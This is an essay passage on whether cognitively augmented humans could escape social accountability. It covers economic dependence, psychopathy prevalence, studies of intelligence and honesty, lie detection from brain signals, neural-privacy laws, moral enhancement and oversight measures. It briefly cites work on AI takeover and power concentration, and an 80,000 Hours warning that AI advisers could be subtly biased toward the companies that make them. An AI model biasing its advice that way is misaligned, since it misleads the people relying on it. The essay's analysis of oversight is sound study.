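Arguments about persuasion, secrecy and strategy apply directly to an augmented person. She could win over a general more easily than an ordinary plotter could, or find the few people whose support mattered. Arguments about how many people a project needs apply to her only if she also has machines. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) note in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even an AI superior to humans at every mental task would have to act through people or remote-controlled machines until good robots existed.

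Someone whose mind ran on a computer would be an exception, because she could copy herself and have the copies serve as officials and planners. The copies could not supply food or chips, though, and they might come to disagree with one another once they had lived different lives.

Machines would create a new dependence. A ruler with an army of drones needs whoever maintains them, supplies their parts and controls their software. If the machines can do all of that themselves, she needs them to keep obeying her. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that nobody can use AI to dominate others unless it reliably does what its operators want. Duvenaud observes that kings who once owned everything ended up as figureheads with little power, and the sole human at the top of an economy she did not understand might lose power in the same way. An augmented person would understand more of that economy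 than other humans, so she might keep control for longer.

### Food, medicine and the price of help

Premise 2 is that great enough augmentation removes external restraint. The strongest objection is that augmented people would still depend on others. A mind in a human body needs food, warmth, medicine and sleep. A brilliant surgeon cannot safely take out her own appendix, and someone who can design a better computer chip still needs a factory to make it, and the mines and power stations that supply the factory. Both also have only 24 hours in a day, however well they think.

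A gain of 50 IQ points would leave nearly all of this dependence in place. The Manhattan Project had some of the most gifted physicists and mathematicians alive, including John von Neumann, and it still took 130,000 people. Duvenaud mentions von Neumann to point out that people of exceptional intelligence have not taken over the world. One man is weak evidence, since he may not have wanted to, but millions of other very clever people have also continued to depend on others for work such as plumbing.

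Money can make this dependence a weaker restraint than it seems. A rich woman buys food from strangers who know nothing about her, and if one shop refused her she could go to another. Her suppliers could hold her to account only if they knew what she had done and acted together. That is easy in a forager camp, where everyone talks to everyone, but difficult in a world market unless a government or a few large banks organise it.

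Comparative advantage gives economists a further reason to expect very unequal people to keep dealing with each other. Under this principle, two people can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an augmented woman can produce 100 designs or 50 meals in a day, and an ordinary man can produce one design or ten meals. She gives up two designs for each meal she makes, while he gives up only a tenth of a design. They both gain if she trades him designs for meals at any rate between a tenth of a design and two designs per meal.

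The principle does not determine where in that range the price will fall. If he sold her ten meals a day, he could earn as much as 20 designs or barely more than one, and a skilled bargainer with many sellers to choose from would probably pay close to the minimum. The principle also does not imply that she would lose much if the trade ended. If she eats three meals a day and pays half a design for each, losing the trade would leave her 4.5 designs a day worse off, which is less than a twentieth of what she can produce. A loss that small would not deter her from a profitable wrong. Losing access to every hospital and factory would deter her far more, but that would happen only if the people who ran them acted together.

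Trade could also stop. If she bought a machine that made meals for a twentieth of a design each, she would pay him no more than that, so ten meals would earn him at most half a design. He would do better to work for himself, as he did before he met her, and he would be no worse off than he was then if he still had his kitchen and land. But by then she might have outbid him for both.

So independence is the hardest of the three escapes, and for anyone with a body it probably requires machines that can replace nearly all human labour. But an augmented person could escape most restraint without full independence if she depended on very few people. Selectorate theory predicts that someone who needs ten helpers will reward those ten well and neglect everyone else, even millions of people, because she needs nothing from them.

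The ten might still object to what she did to the others, especially if their friends and families were among them. Rulers have long guarded against this by hiring foreign bodyguards, as the Byzantine emperors did with Scandinavians, and she could choose her helpers in the same way.

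## Character, intelligence and who would be augmented first

Selectorate theory treats rulers as much alike, because any ruler will reward the people he needs to stay in power. But the fewer people a ruler needs, the more his treatment of everyone else depends on his own character. Kuwaiti and Norwegian diplomats in New York had the same immunity from parking fines, but only the Kuwaitis routinely parked illegally. The safety of living among augmented people would therefore depend partly on who was augmented, and on whether greater intelligence would improve their character.

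### How common dark traits are

Psychologists often study callous and exploitative people by measuring four "dark traits". Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe psychopathy as callousness and impulsiveness with little empathy or guilt, and narcissism as an inflated sense of one's own importance. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, and sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. People who score high on one trait tend to score high on the others. All four traits vary by degree, so the number of "psychopaths" in a population depends on the cutoff researchers choose.

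In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) combined 15 studies with a total of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. Estimates of the prevalence of psychopathy ranged from 0% to 21% across individual samples.

| Group or measure | Estimated share with psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
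| Psychopathy Checklist | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other measures | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

The Psychopathy Checklist, which clinicians score from interviews and records, is the standard measure. Its author developed it in prisons, and some of its items concern juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so it may miss callous people who never get caught. Studies that use questionnaires can overcount instead, because several of them classed anyone who scored more than 1.5 or 2 standard deviations above average as a psychopath. If scores are normally distributed, those cutoffs would label about 7% or 2% of any population as psychopaths, however well they behaved.

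The 12.9% figure for organisations comes from only three studies with 668 people. One covered American managers, but the others covered Australian purchasing staff and an advertising agency where nearly half the participants were low-level employees. If 12.9% and 1.9% were both correct, psychopaths would be more than seven times as likely as other people to end up in such workplaces. That is hard to believe for a purchasing department, so the figure is weak evidence that psychopaths rise to senior positions.

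Althaus and Baumann worry about people with very strong dark traits because such people often want power, sometimes get it and can do enormous harm with it. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler had a film made of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extreme ideologies may explain more than personality does. They also point to men who rose within autocratic systems and governed comparatively well, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew. A selectorate theorist could reply that these men depended on different coalitions, but that would not apply to someone who needed no coalition.

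Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people combine cruelty and a lack of guilt with good self-control. Impulsive psychopaths tend to go to prison, where most research on psychopathy takes place, so psychologists know least about patient psychopaths. Such people can also lie on questionnaires and charm the acquaintances who might be asked about them. More intelligence would presumably help them do both. Althaus and Baumann conclude that extremely intelligent sadists and psychopaths would pose risks greater than any plausible benefit.

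### The chance of at least one abuser

If a share a of people would abuse unaccountable capability, and n people have it, the chance that at least one of them would abuse it is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a at 1% and n at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Share who would abuse it | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
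| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of having at least one potential abuser among 100 holders below 5%, no more than about one person in 1,950 could be a potential abuser. Estimates of psychopathy are far too imprecise to show whether potential abusers are that rare. Most psychopaths might not do anything terrible, and some people without dark traits would do terrible things for a cause.

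The formula assumes that each holder's conduct is independent of the others', which makes at least one abuser likely but a hundred almost impossible. If the 100 holders were copies of one scanned brain, they would all behave alike at first, so there would be a 1% chance of 100 abusers and a 99% chance of none. A close group with strong common norms would fall somewhere in between. The expected number of abusers is one in every case.

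Ordinary societies survive many potential abusers because everyone else can restrain them. If 100 people had powers that no one outside the group could check, only the other 99 could stop an abuser among them, and they might fail if she could hide from them too or acted before they noticed.

### Who would seek power or augmentation

The calculation also assumes that the holders are a random sample of humanity. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that anyone who seized power over the world would probably be worse than average, because people willing to do so are more likely to have dark traits. To use invented figures, if 2% of people had strong dark traits and were ten times as likely as others to attempt to seize power, they would make up 17% of those who tried.

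Davidson also suggests that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on her respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on her long-term aims. A usurper might therefore sincerely want everyone to be happy. But she would be willing to override them, and the people she ruled would have to hope that her idea of happiness resembled theirs.

He also points out, more hopefully, that people with dark traits often harm others as a means to something else, such as wealth or safety from rivals. A ruler who already had everything she wanted would have less reason to do so, and might behave better once her power was secure. This is plausible for theft and the murder of rivals, but not for sadism or revenge, which Forethought's essay also mentions. Hitler, for example, gained no safety from watching the film of the executions. A secure ruler would also no longer need to treat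 people well in return for their help, and her indifference could do as much damage as malice.

Seeking augmentation is different from seeking power, and most people with brain implants so far have been patients. Still, Benson-Tilsen suggests in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that early users of strong amplification might be unusually willing to violate norms. If most people thought the technology unwise, those who used it anyway would tend to be reckless, selfish or too sure of themselves. Parents who chose it for their children might want recruits for a cause. Amplified people might become antisocial if others persecuted them. Someone who had always been the cleverest person in the room might be too confident in her judgement about when to break a rule.

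A group of such people could make this worse. Benson-Tilsen imagines a first cohort who talk mainly to one another, agree too readily and stop noticing one another's faults, while the public trusts them too much. He does not endorse all of these possibilities.

The selection he describes would be strongest among adults who chose an implant for themselves, and weaker among children born from selected embryos, who had no say in the matter. Althaus and Baumann attribute roughly 30–50% of the variation in adult personality to genes, and only 5–25% to the home environment that siblings share. If the genetic share is 40% and genetic effects simply add up, two parents who are each two standard deviations more reckless than average would have children who average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean from genes alone. The selection should also weaken as a technology becomes common. In several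 Western countries, 2–8% of babies are now born through in vitro fertilisation, and few people would call their parents transgressive. But the first people to use a technology might gain a lead that later users could not close.

### Intelligence and cooperation

Even if the first augmented people were no better than average, greater intelligence might improve them. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) found that groups of people with higher intelligence learned to cooperate much more. According to the working-paper version, they tested 792 participants at a British university. In the main sessions, they divided students by their scores on a reasoning test, without telling them, and had each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

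If both players cooperated in a round, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another. High-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally at first, but cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. Much of the gap came from low scorers who defected just after both players had cooperated, giving up a profitable partnership for two extra points.

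In games where defecting brought no immediate gain, the high- and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally once they had settled on a pattern. That suggests intelligence helped people give up a small gain to keep a larger future benefit. It did not seem to make them kinder, since the two groups gave similar answers when Proto and colleagues asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

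When the chance of another round fell from 75% to 50%, the high-scoring groups cooperated about as little as the low-scoring ones, apart from one unusual session. Cooperating could still be the better choice, but it was riskier. A player who cooperates until her partner defects does better than one who always defects only if enough of her possible partners follow the same policy. The required share is 16% at the higher chance, when a pair plays four rounds on average, and 38% at the lower one, when a pair plays two. Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent people "are not unconditional cooperators".

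In this game a partner sees every defection at once and can respond in the next round. Intelligence helped players appreciate the future cooperation they would lose, which is f in the cost model. A person who can hide her actions or doesn't need other people has little of this to lose, and with the same foresight she would see that cheating was safe.

A 2009 study by Burks and colleagues, as described by Proto and colleagues, suggests the opposite. One player could send money to another, who could then send some back. The pair played only once, so a selfish second player had no reason to return anything. More intelligent people sent more as first players. As second players, they returned more to those who had been generous and less to those who had not. This looks like a real preference for repaying kindness, although it might fade towards people whose kindness no longer made any difference.

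An augmented person would also know that she was more able than most people, and this knowledge may itself reduce cooperation. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players about each other's intelligence. In the prisoner's dilemma, more intelligent players trusted less able partners less, and cooperation suffered. In another game, both players gained by coordinating but each preferred a different outcome. The more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred when the two were not very unequal, but accepted the one their partner preferred when the inequality was greater.

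### Intelligence and honesty

People cooperate in these games partly out of calculation, so private die rolls are a better test of inner restraint. In *Clever enough to tell the truth*, Ruffle and Tobol (2016) asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and let them leave their base half an hour earlier on a Thursday for every point they reported. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance assessment were more honest on average. Ruffle and Tobol found the same among 156 civilians who rolled for cash. Two measures of cognitive ability predicted the civilians' honesty, but their answers to questions about how honest they were did not.

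This is the most encouraging evidence against Premise 3, but it compares different people, so it does not show what would happen if one person became more intelligent. People with high scores may have had easier lives or more to lose from a bad reputation. They may also have thought harder about the chance that the army could check. The prize was also small, at most three hours of free time.

Intelligent people may be less honest when they can tell themselves that a lie does good. In *Understanding the Link between Intelligence and Lying*, a 2021 working paper, people who scored high on a reasoning test reported die rolls honestly when they would keep the money, but showed no aversion to lying when the money would go to a charity. What appears to be the published version, *Is there a link between intelligence and lying?* (2023), reports only "limited evidence" that more intelligent people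 lie more for charity. If the effect is real, it matters a lot for augmented people, who would often have large, admirable projects to fund.

### Whether able people make better excuses

Lying for charity is easier to excuse than lying for cash, and a more intelligent person might be better at finding excuses. The best-known evidence concerns politics. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave Americans tables of numbers that were easy to misread. For example, a table might show that crime fell in 200 of 300 cities that banned carrying concealed handguns, and in 80 of 100 cities that did not. The larger number makes the ban look successful, but crime fell in only 67% of the cities with a ban, compared with 80% of the others.

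In a study by Kahan and colleagues, people who were good with numbers interpreted tables of data more accurately when the topic was neutral. When the topic was gun control, they did so mainly if the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed more than the least numerate ones. The researchers concluded that people use their reasoning ability selectively to protect beliefs that matter to their group. An augmented person might similarly use her reasoning ability to protect the belief that she had done nothing wrong.

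Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, people reasoned in favour of their own side, but the more numerate did so no more than others. In correspondence on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), the lead author attributed the difference partly to sample size, while a colleague said the work had reduced their faith in the general rule. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration and reproduced the basic effect, but did not find that highly numerate people were more polarised. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* calls the science "hardly settled" and lists several failures, including a 2023 study designed to meet objections to earlier replications.

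The evidence therefore seems too weak to claim that clever people rationalise more than others. There is stronger evidence that people of all abilities favour convenient conclusions, and nothing in these studies suggests that intelligence stops them from doing so. Even if a very intelligent person made no more excuses than other people, hers might do more harm, because fewer people could see what was wrong with them.

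### Understanding and wisdom

Better understanding would plausibly widen a person's concern for others, because much cruelty depends on mistakes, such as the belief that the victims feel little or deserve what they get. The Europeans Hume described would have lost their excuse for mistreating Indigenous people if they had seen the facts more clearly. Someone who already cares about suffering may also notice, when she thinks harder, that a stranger's pain is no different from a friend's. Benson-Tilsen's broad definition of intelligence includes wisdom, good judgement and empathy, so amplifying intelligence in that sense would help with all three.

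But understanding what someone feels is different from caring about it. Althaus and Baumann note that some psychopaths read other people extremely well. A psychopath who understood her victims' feelings even better would use that to manipulate them. More understanding probably leads people who already care about others to care more widely, and makes people who don't care better at getting what they want. If so, augmentation would increase the moral differences between people, which is dangerous when a single abuser can do great harm.

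The philosopher Mark Walker warns in Gizmodo's *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?* that people who became brilliant at mathematics and physics without matching virtues might grow pig-headed and supremely confident, or use their abilities for evil. He would want self-reflection and modesty to increase along with intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point by comparing an augmented person to a three-year-old with an adult's strength. An augmented adult would already have adult self-control, but she learned it while facing the temptations of an ordinary life, where losing her temper might end a friendship or get her fired. That self-control might be no more adequate to her new abilities than a child's would be to an adult's body.

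### Values that change during augmentation

A person's values might also change as her abilities grew. Davidson observes that people a thousand years ago might have said that God alone was good, though they also loved friends, stories and games, and that this morality did not survive scientific and intellectual progress. Changes that large took centuries of argument among many people, but an augmented person might go through one in a few years, with nobody able to follow her reasoning.

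Some changes in values would come from learning. A woman who came to understand how farm animals suffer might stop eating meat, and she could explain why. Other changes might be side effects of the technology. Walker thinks evolution has struck a balance among different kinds of intelligence, and that nobody can be sure what altering one would do to the rest. If an implant slightly weakened a woman's response to other people's faces, she might find their troubles tedious and then think of good reasons to ignore them. Either kind of change could feel like insight to the person who underwent it. Someone augmented before birth would have no earlier values to compare with her present ones.

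Competition could change values as well. Althaus and Baumann recommend carefully screening the first people to have their brains copied onto a computer, but warn that dark traits could reappear if ruthless copies outcompeted kind ones.

Small risks of this sort add up over a long life. Suppose 100 augmented people began with good values, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of becoming an abuser. Over 50 years, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 99%. The true yearly risk might be much lower, since dark traits seem fairly stable in ordinary adults, but that evidence comes from people with unaltered brains. Changes for the better would not cancel the risk, because one person becoming kinder would not undo the harm done by another who became cruel.

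## Ways to keep augmented people accountable

Even if only kind and sensible people were augmented, some could change afterwards, so other people would still need ways to hold them to account. The hardest test of any such measure comes when the person it governs is more capable than the people who run it.

### Many augmented people instead of one

An augmented person beyond the reach of social checks would be less dangerous if many others had the same abilities. These peers could see through her lies and help the police catch her. She might also depend on them for things that only they could offer, such as conversation at her own level.

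In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen defends his assumption of open access. He argues that restricting amplification to morally good people is largely infeasible, and that keeping it from others would justifiably cause a lot of conflict. But he expects equal access only after the expensive early stages of development, so the first augmented people might still form the close-knit group he warns about.

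Equally powerful people may also make a deal at everyone else's expense instead of restraining one another. In 43 BC Mark Antony, Octavian and Lepidus each commanded an army and had reason to fear the other two, but they divided Rome's western provinces among themselves and drew up a joint list of enemies to kill, including the orator Cicero. People without armies suffered under this alliance, and again when it later collapsed into civil war.

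Competition law offers a partial remedy. Many countries waive the fine for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, so every member has to worry that another will confess first. This can work even if the companies are cleverer than the regulators, as long as the regulators are able to fine the rest. A group of augmented people who had gained impunity together would not have this incentive to confess, because none of them would face a fine.

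A larger group is also more likely to include an abuser. The other members would probably have time to expose a fraud, but perhaps not to stop someone from releasing an engineered virus.

### Slower augmentation

If the most augmented people gain r IQ points a year and institutions take L years to adapt, the institutions stay about r × L points behind. If L is 20 years, a gain of half a point a year leaves a gap of 10 points, which courts and employers already handle, while a gain of 2.5 points a year leaves a gap of 50. A slow increase could therefore limit all three kinds of escape. It avoids testing whether people would stay decent with superior ability, because it keeps anyone from getting far ahead.

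Benson-Tilsen argues that fast change would disrupt a society's ability to regulate dangerous technology, because that ability has adapted to present conditions. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests that AI could progress so quickly that elections would be too far apart to have much influence.

The main difficulty is that competition rewards whoever moves first. Two countries might both be safer if both went slowly, but each could fear that the other would cheat. Cheating might not take a whole country's resources, either. One comment under Benson-Tilsen's essay guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong amplification of embryos technically possible within five to ten years. Another suggests doing the work somewhere with advanced biomedical research and a hands-off government, such as Singapore or Costa Rica. If these rough guesses are even nearly right, a single billionaire could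 fund the work despite a treaty.

A government would be less tempted to secretly amplify embryos than to secretly use implants. It would have to wait about 20 years for the children to grow up, and its rivals could find out and respond in the meantime. An implant or a mind running on a computer might bring an advantage within months.

### Reciprocal transparency

The writer David Brin proposed in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that people accept widespread surveillance on condition that they can watch the powerful in return. He argues in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that privacy rules never work when elites write them. In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, he recommends "sousveillance", or watching from below, to hold elites accountable.

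The security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that mutual disclosure does not help when one side has much more power than the other. He gives the example of a police officer who asks for a driver's identity card. The officer can use the name to search databases or open a file on the driver, but seeing the officer's card gives the driver no comparable power. Brin has rejected the criticism, according to Wikiwand's *The Transparent Society*.

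Transparency raises the chance of discovery, p in the cost model, so it only deters people who depend on concealment. New York knew which diplomats had parked illegally, but this made little difference until the city could punish them. Schneier's objection is therefore strongest when the person being watched can't be punished.

Equal access to information would also favour whoever could learn more from it. An augmented woman might predict her neighbours' plans from their shopping, while they read her accounts and missed a fraud. It would make more sense to require more openness from people with more power, as many countries do when they make politicians disclose their finances.

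### Reading intentions from the brain

A brain implant could in principle reveal more about its user than any camera. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with paralysis or severe speech difficulties who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. A system used signals from the electrodes to decode sentences that participants deliberately imagined saying. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got 26% to 54% of the words wrong.

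It also picked up some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, such as silent counting. But when they thought freely about a prompt, the output was mostly gibberish. The researchers also found two ways to protect privacy. They trained one decoder to ignore inner speech and built another that started only when the user silently said a password, which it handled correctly 98.75% of the time.

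One participant could remember a sequence of arrows as words or as a picture. She made no mistakes either way, but the electrodes picked up the sequence much more clearly when she used words. So an unaugmented person can already hide some of her thinking from a decoder, and an augmented one might learn to hide far more.

Detecting lies is harder than decoding words. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, scanned 33 people who could send a stranger a false message to earn more money. For each person, a computer program trained on the other participants' scans tried to tell the average "lie" image from the average "truth" image, and it succeeded 78.8% of the time. When it compared single decisions, one lie and one truth, it rated the lie as more deceptive only 56.6% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

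Such a program would be nearly useless for flagging lies. If its scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, and it is set to flag 5% of truthful statements, it would catch only about 8% of lies.

The program was also partly detecting selfishness as well as lying. In a control task, people could be selfish without lying, by writing "I prefer that you choose option A". The program identified these selfish choices about as well as it had identified lies. Lee and colleagues developed a training method that removes the signals common to both and can tell deception from honest selfishness, but they tested it with small stakes in a laboratory.

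Higher accuracy figures need similar caution. *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection* describes a study of ten people that reached 81.9% accuracy. *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials* acknowledges that many experiments tell participants when to lie, which leaves out the motives and emotions of a real lie. *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies* describes a program trained to distinguish chances to lie for one's own benefit from chances to lie for someone else's. The program was 98.6% accurate, but the experimenters had arranged in advance who would benefit.

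Preparing to lie takes mental effort that sensors can detect, according to *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing to tell a lie* (Setionago, 2026). The signs of that effort might be weakest in a very intelligent person, who would find lying easier.

### Mental-privacy laws

By mid-2026, five American states (Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont) had laws restricting access to brain data, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Colorado and Montana require businesses to get express consent before collecting or using neural data, KFF Health News reports. The states define neural data differently. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*, so it excludes signals from nerves in the arm.

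The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) recognises rights to freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised access to brain activity. In February, Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) listed the bill among those that would let individuals sue, but the version the governor signed in May contains no such provision. The act gives an advisory council until January 2027 to propose definitions.

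California adopted a law on workplace surveillance in September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), it bars employers from using AI-based surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation. The ban covers state and local government, so California could not use such tools to monitor its own augmented officials. It exempts some aircraft and defence work where federal rules or contracts make the tools reasonably necessary.

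The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case. The MIND Act, a bill from late 2025, would direct the commission to work on protecting such data, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Beyond Classification*.

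These laws mainly protect ordinary people from companies and employers, and weakening them for everyone to watch a few people would be a mistake. A narrower rule could require monitoring only for people who sought exceptional abilities or offices, as airline pilots accept medical examinations. But someone more capable than the people monitoring them might alter the implant or control what it detected, and a reading that falsely showed they were honest could be worse than no reading.

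### Moral enhancement

In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue for strengthening people's inner restraint directly. They observe that it is easier to do great harm than great good. One person can kill many people in minutes but can rarely save as many. As knowledge spreads, more people gain the means to cause a catastrophe, and even a tiny share with bad intentions would be enough.

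Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu conclude that people should improve their moral character along with their intelligence. They think altruism and the sense of justice have a partly biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes might eventually strengthen them. They argue that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory because those who most need it are the least likely to want it. Vermont's law, by contrast, recognises a right to protection from unauthorised changes to mental functions critical to personality.

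Moral enhancement would raise g, the inner cost of doing wrong, and so could restrain someone who had achieved concealment, impunity and independence.

John Harris objects in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong. He would rather improve people's reasoning. Persson and Savulescu reply that some people are naturally kinder than others, and nobody considers them less free. Their reply is persuasive for a treatment that makes someone care more about others, but less so for one that blocks her choices. Persson and Savulescu later imagine a "God Machine" that reads everyone's mind and intervenes only when someone is about to decide on a grave wrong such as murder. They concede that it would take away some freedom, but think this could be worth it. Another problem is that an augmented person might reprogram the machine.

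Existing drugs fall far short of what Persson and Savulescu hope for. In *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior Through Effects on Harm Aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues tested citalopram, an antidepressant that affects the brain chemical serotonin. A single dose made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, but also less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. A drug that made everyone gentler could therefore make them less willing to punish people who treat others unfairly.

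In a 2015 experiment, Crockett's team let people pay to prevent electric shocks to themselves or a stranger. On a placebo, they paid about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. On citalopram, they paid 60 and 73 pence. Both amounts were about two-thirds higher, which suggests that the drug increased a general dislike of harm more than a particular concern for others.

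The hormone oxytocin once looked promising, after *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (Kosfeld and colleagues, 2005) reported that a nasal spray of it made people more willing to trust strangers with money. A much larger study, *A Registered Replication Study on Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck and colleagues, 2020), found no overall effect. More trust might not help anyway if it made ordinary people easier to deceive.

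In *Increasing Honesty in Humans with Noninvasive Brain Stimulation* (2017), Michel Maréchal and colleagues passed a weak current through part of the brain's right frontal lobe while people reported private die rolls for money. Cheating fell, but the number who cheated at every opportunity did not. The current also had no effect when the money went to someone else. So it failed with the two kinds of people who would be most worrying if augmented, those who feel no conflict about cheating and those who cheat for a cause.

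These experiments studied brief effects on small decisions, and nobody has shown that a treatment can make a callous person care about others for years. Kindness is also hard to measure, since a clever person can give the right answers to a questionnaire about it. Benson-Tilsen remarks that a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase. He thinks it might be good to let people influence such traits in themselves, but warns of coercion.

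If a lasting treatment existed and made a person care deeply about others, it could keep working even if she had superior abilities, because she would have reason to keep caring. But if it made her only vaguely uneasy, she might look for a way to get rid of the unease.

### AI tools for ordinary people and institutions

Ordinary people could also use AI to narrow the gap with augmented people. An auditor might have it search millions of transactions for fraud, and a voter might use it to understand a complicated law. Such tools mainly make it harder to hide things, though they could also help the police enforce a judgment.

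80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best AI systems widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers, requiring AI developers to disclose what their systems can do, and building data centres in several democracies. It is mainly concerned with people who control large AI workforces, but the same measures could help against an augmented person who relied on such a workforce.

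A larger number of investigators can make up for some difference in ability, even though she could use the same tools, and probably use them better. Suppose 50 investigators each have an independent 2% chance of discovering her crime. Together they have a 64% chance. If her own AI helps her halve each investigator's chance, their combined chance drops to 39%, and it would take about 100 investigators to bring it back to its original level.

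This advantage disappears if all the investigators rely on the same AI system, because they would all miss whatever it misses. The danger is greater if she built the system. 80,000 Hours warns that AI advisers could be subtly biased in favour of the companies that make them, by design or by accident. Governments and auditors would do better to use systems from several independent suppliers, even if some were weaker.

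Stronger oversight could also make the overseers dangerous. 80,000 Hours notes that giving officials more control over AI companies might stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for the officials to do so. Those officials might be augmented themselves.

### Whether each measure works against a more capable person

The table compares the measures by which way of escaping accountability each one addresses and whether it would still work on someone more capable than the people who run it.

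| Measure | Escape it mainly addresses | Whether it still works |
|---|---|---|
| Many augmented people | Concealment and impunity | Yes, unless they collude |
| Slower augmentation | All three | It prevents a large gap, but offers little protection after one opens |
| Reciprocal transparency | Concealment | Partly, if people understand what they see |
| Brain monitoring | Concealment | Probably not, if she can alter the implant or disguise her thoughts |
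| Moral enhancement | None directly, but it could restrain her despite all three | Yes, if it lasts and she does not reverse it |
| AI tools for others | Concealment, and impunity to some extent | Only if their tools or numbers offset her ability |

Some checks on an augmented person do not require anyone to outwit her. Danish employees hid almost none of the income their employers also reported, and greater intelligence would not have helped them much unless they could also change the employer's records. Rules that require many people to approve a dangerous act work similarly. If she had a 90% chance of persuading any one official, she would have only about a 35% chance of persuading all ten officials if they decided independently. Such a rule would also block many good projects, so it is better suited to acts that could do great and irreversible harm than to everyday decisions.

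An augmented person might still bribe the officials meant to hold her accountable, choose them herself or get them to influence one another. A legislature could make this harder by selecting the officials at random and keeping their names secret until they vote. It would have to adopt these rules while augmented people still needed its permission, because anyone who had already escaped every form of accountability would have no reason to accept them.
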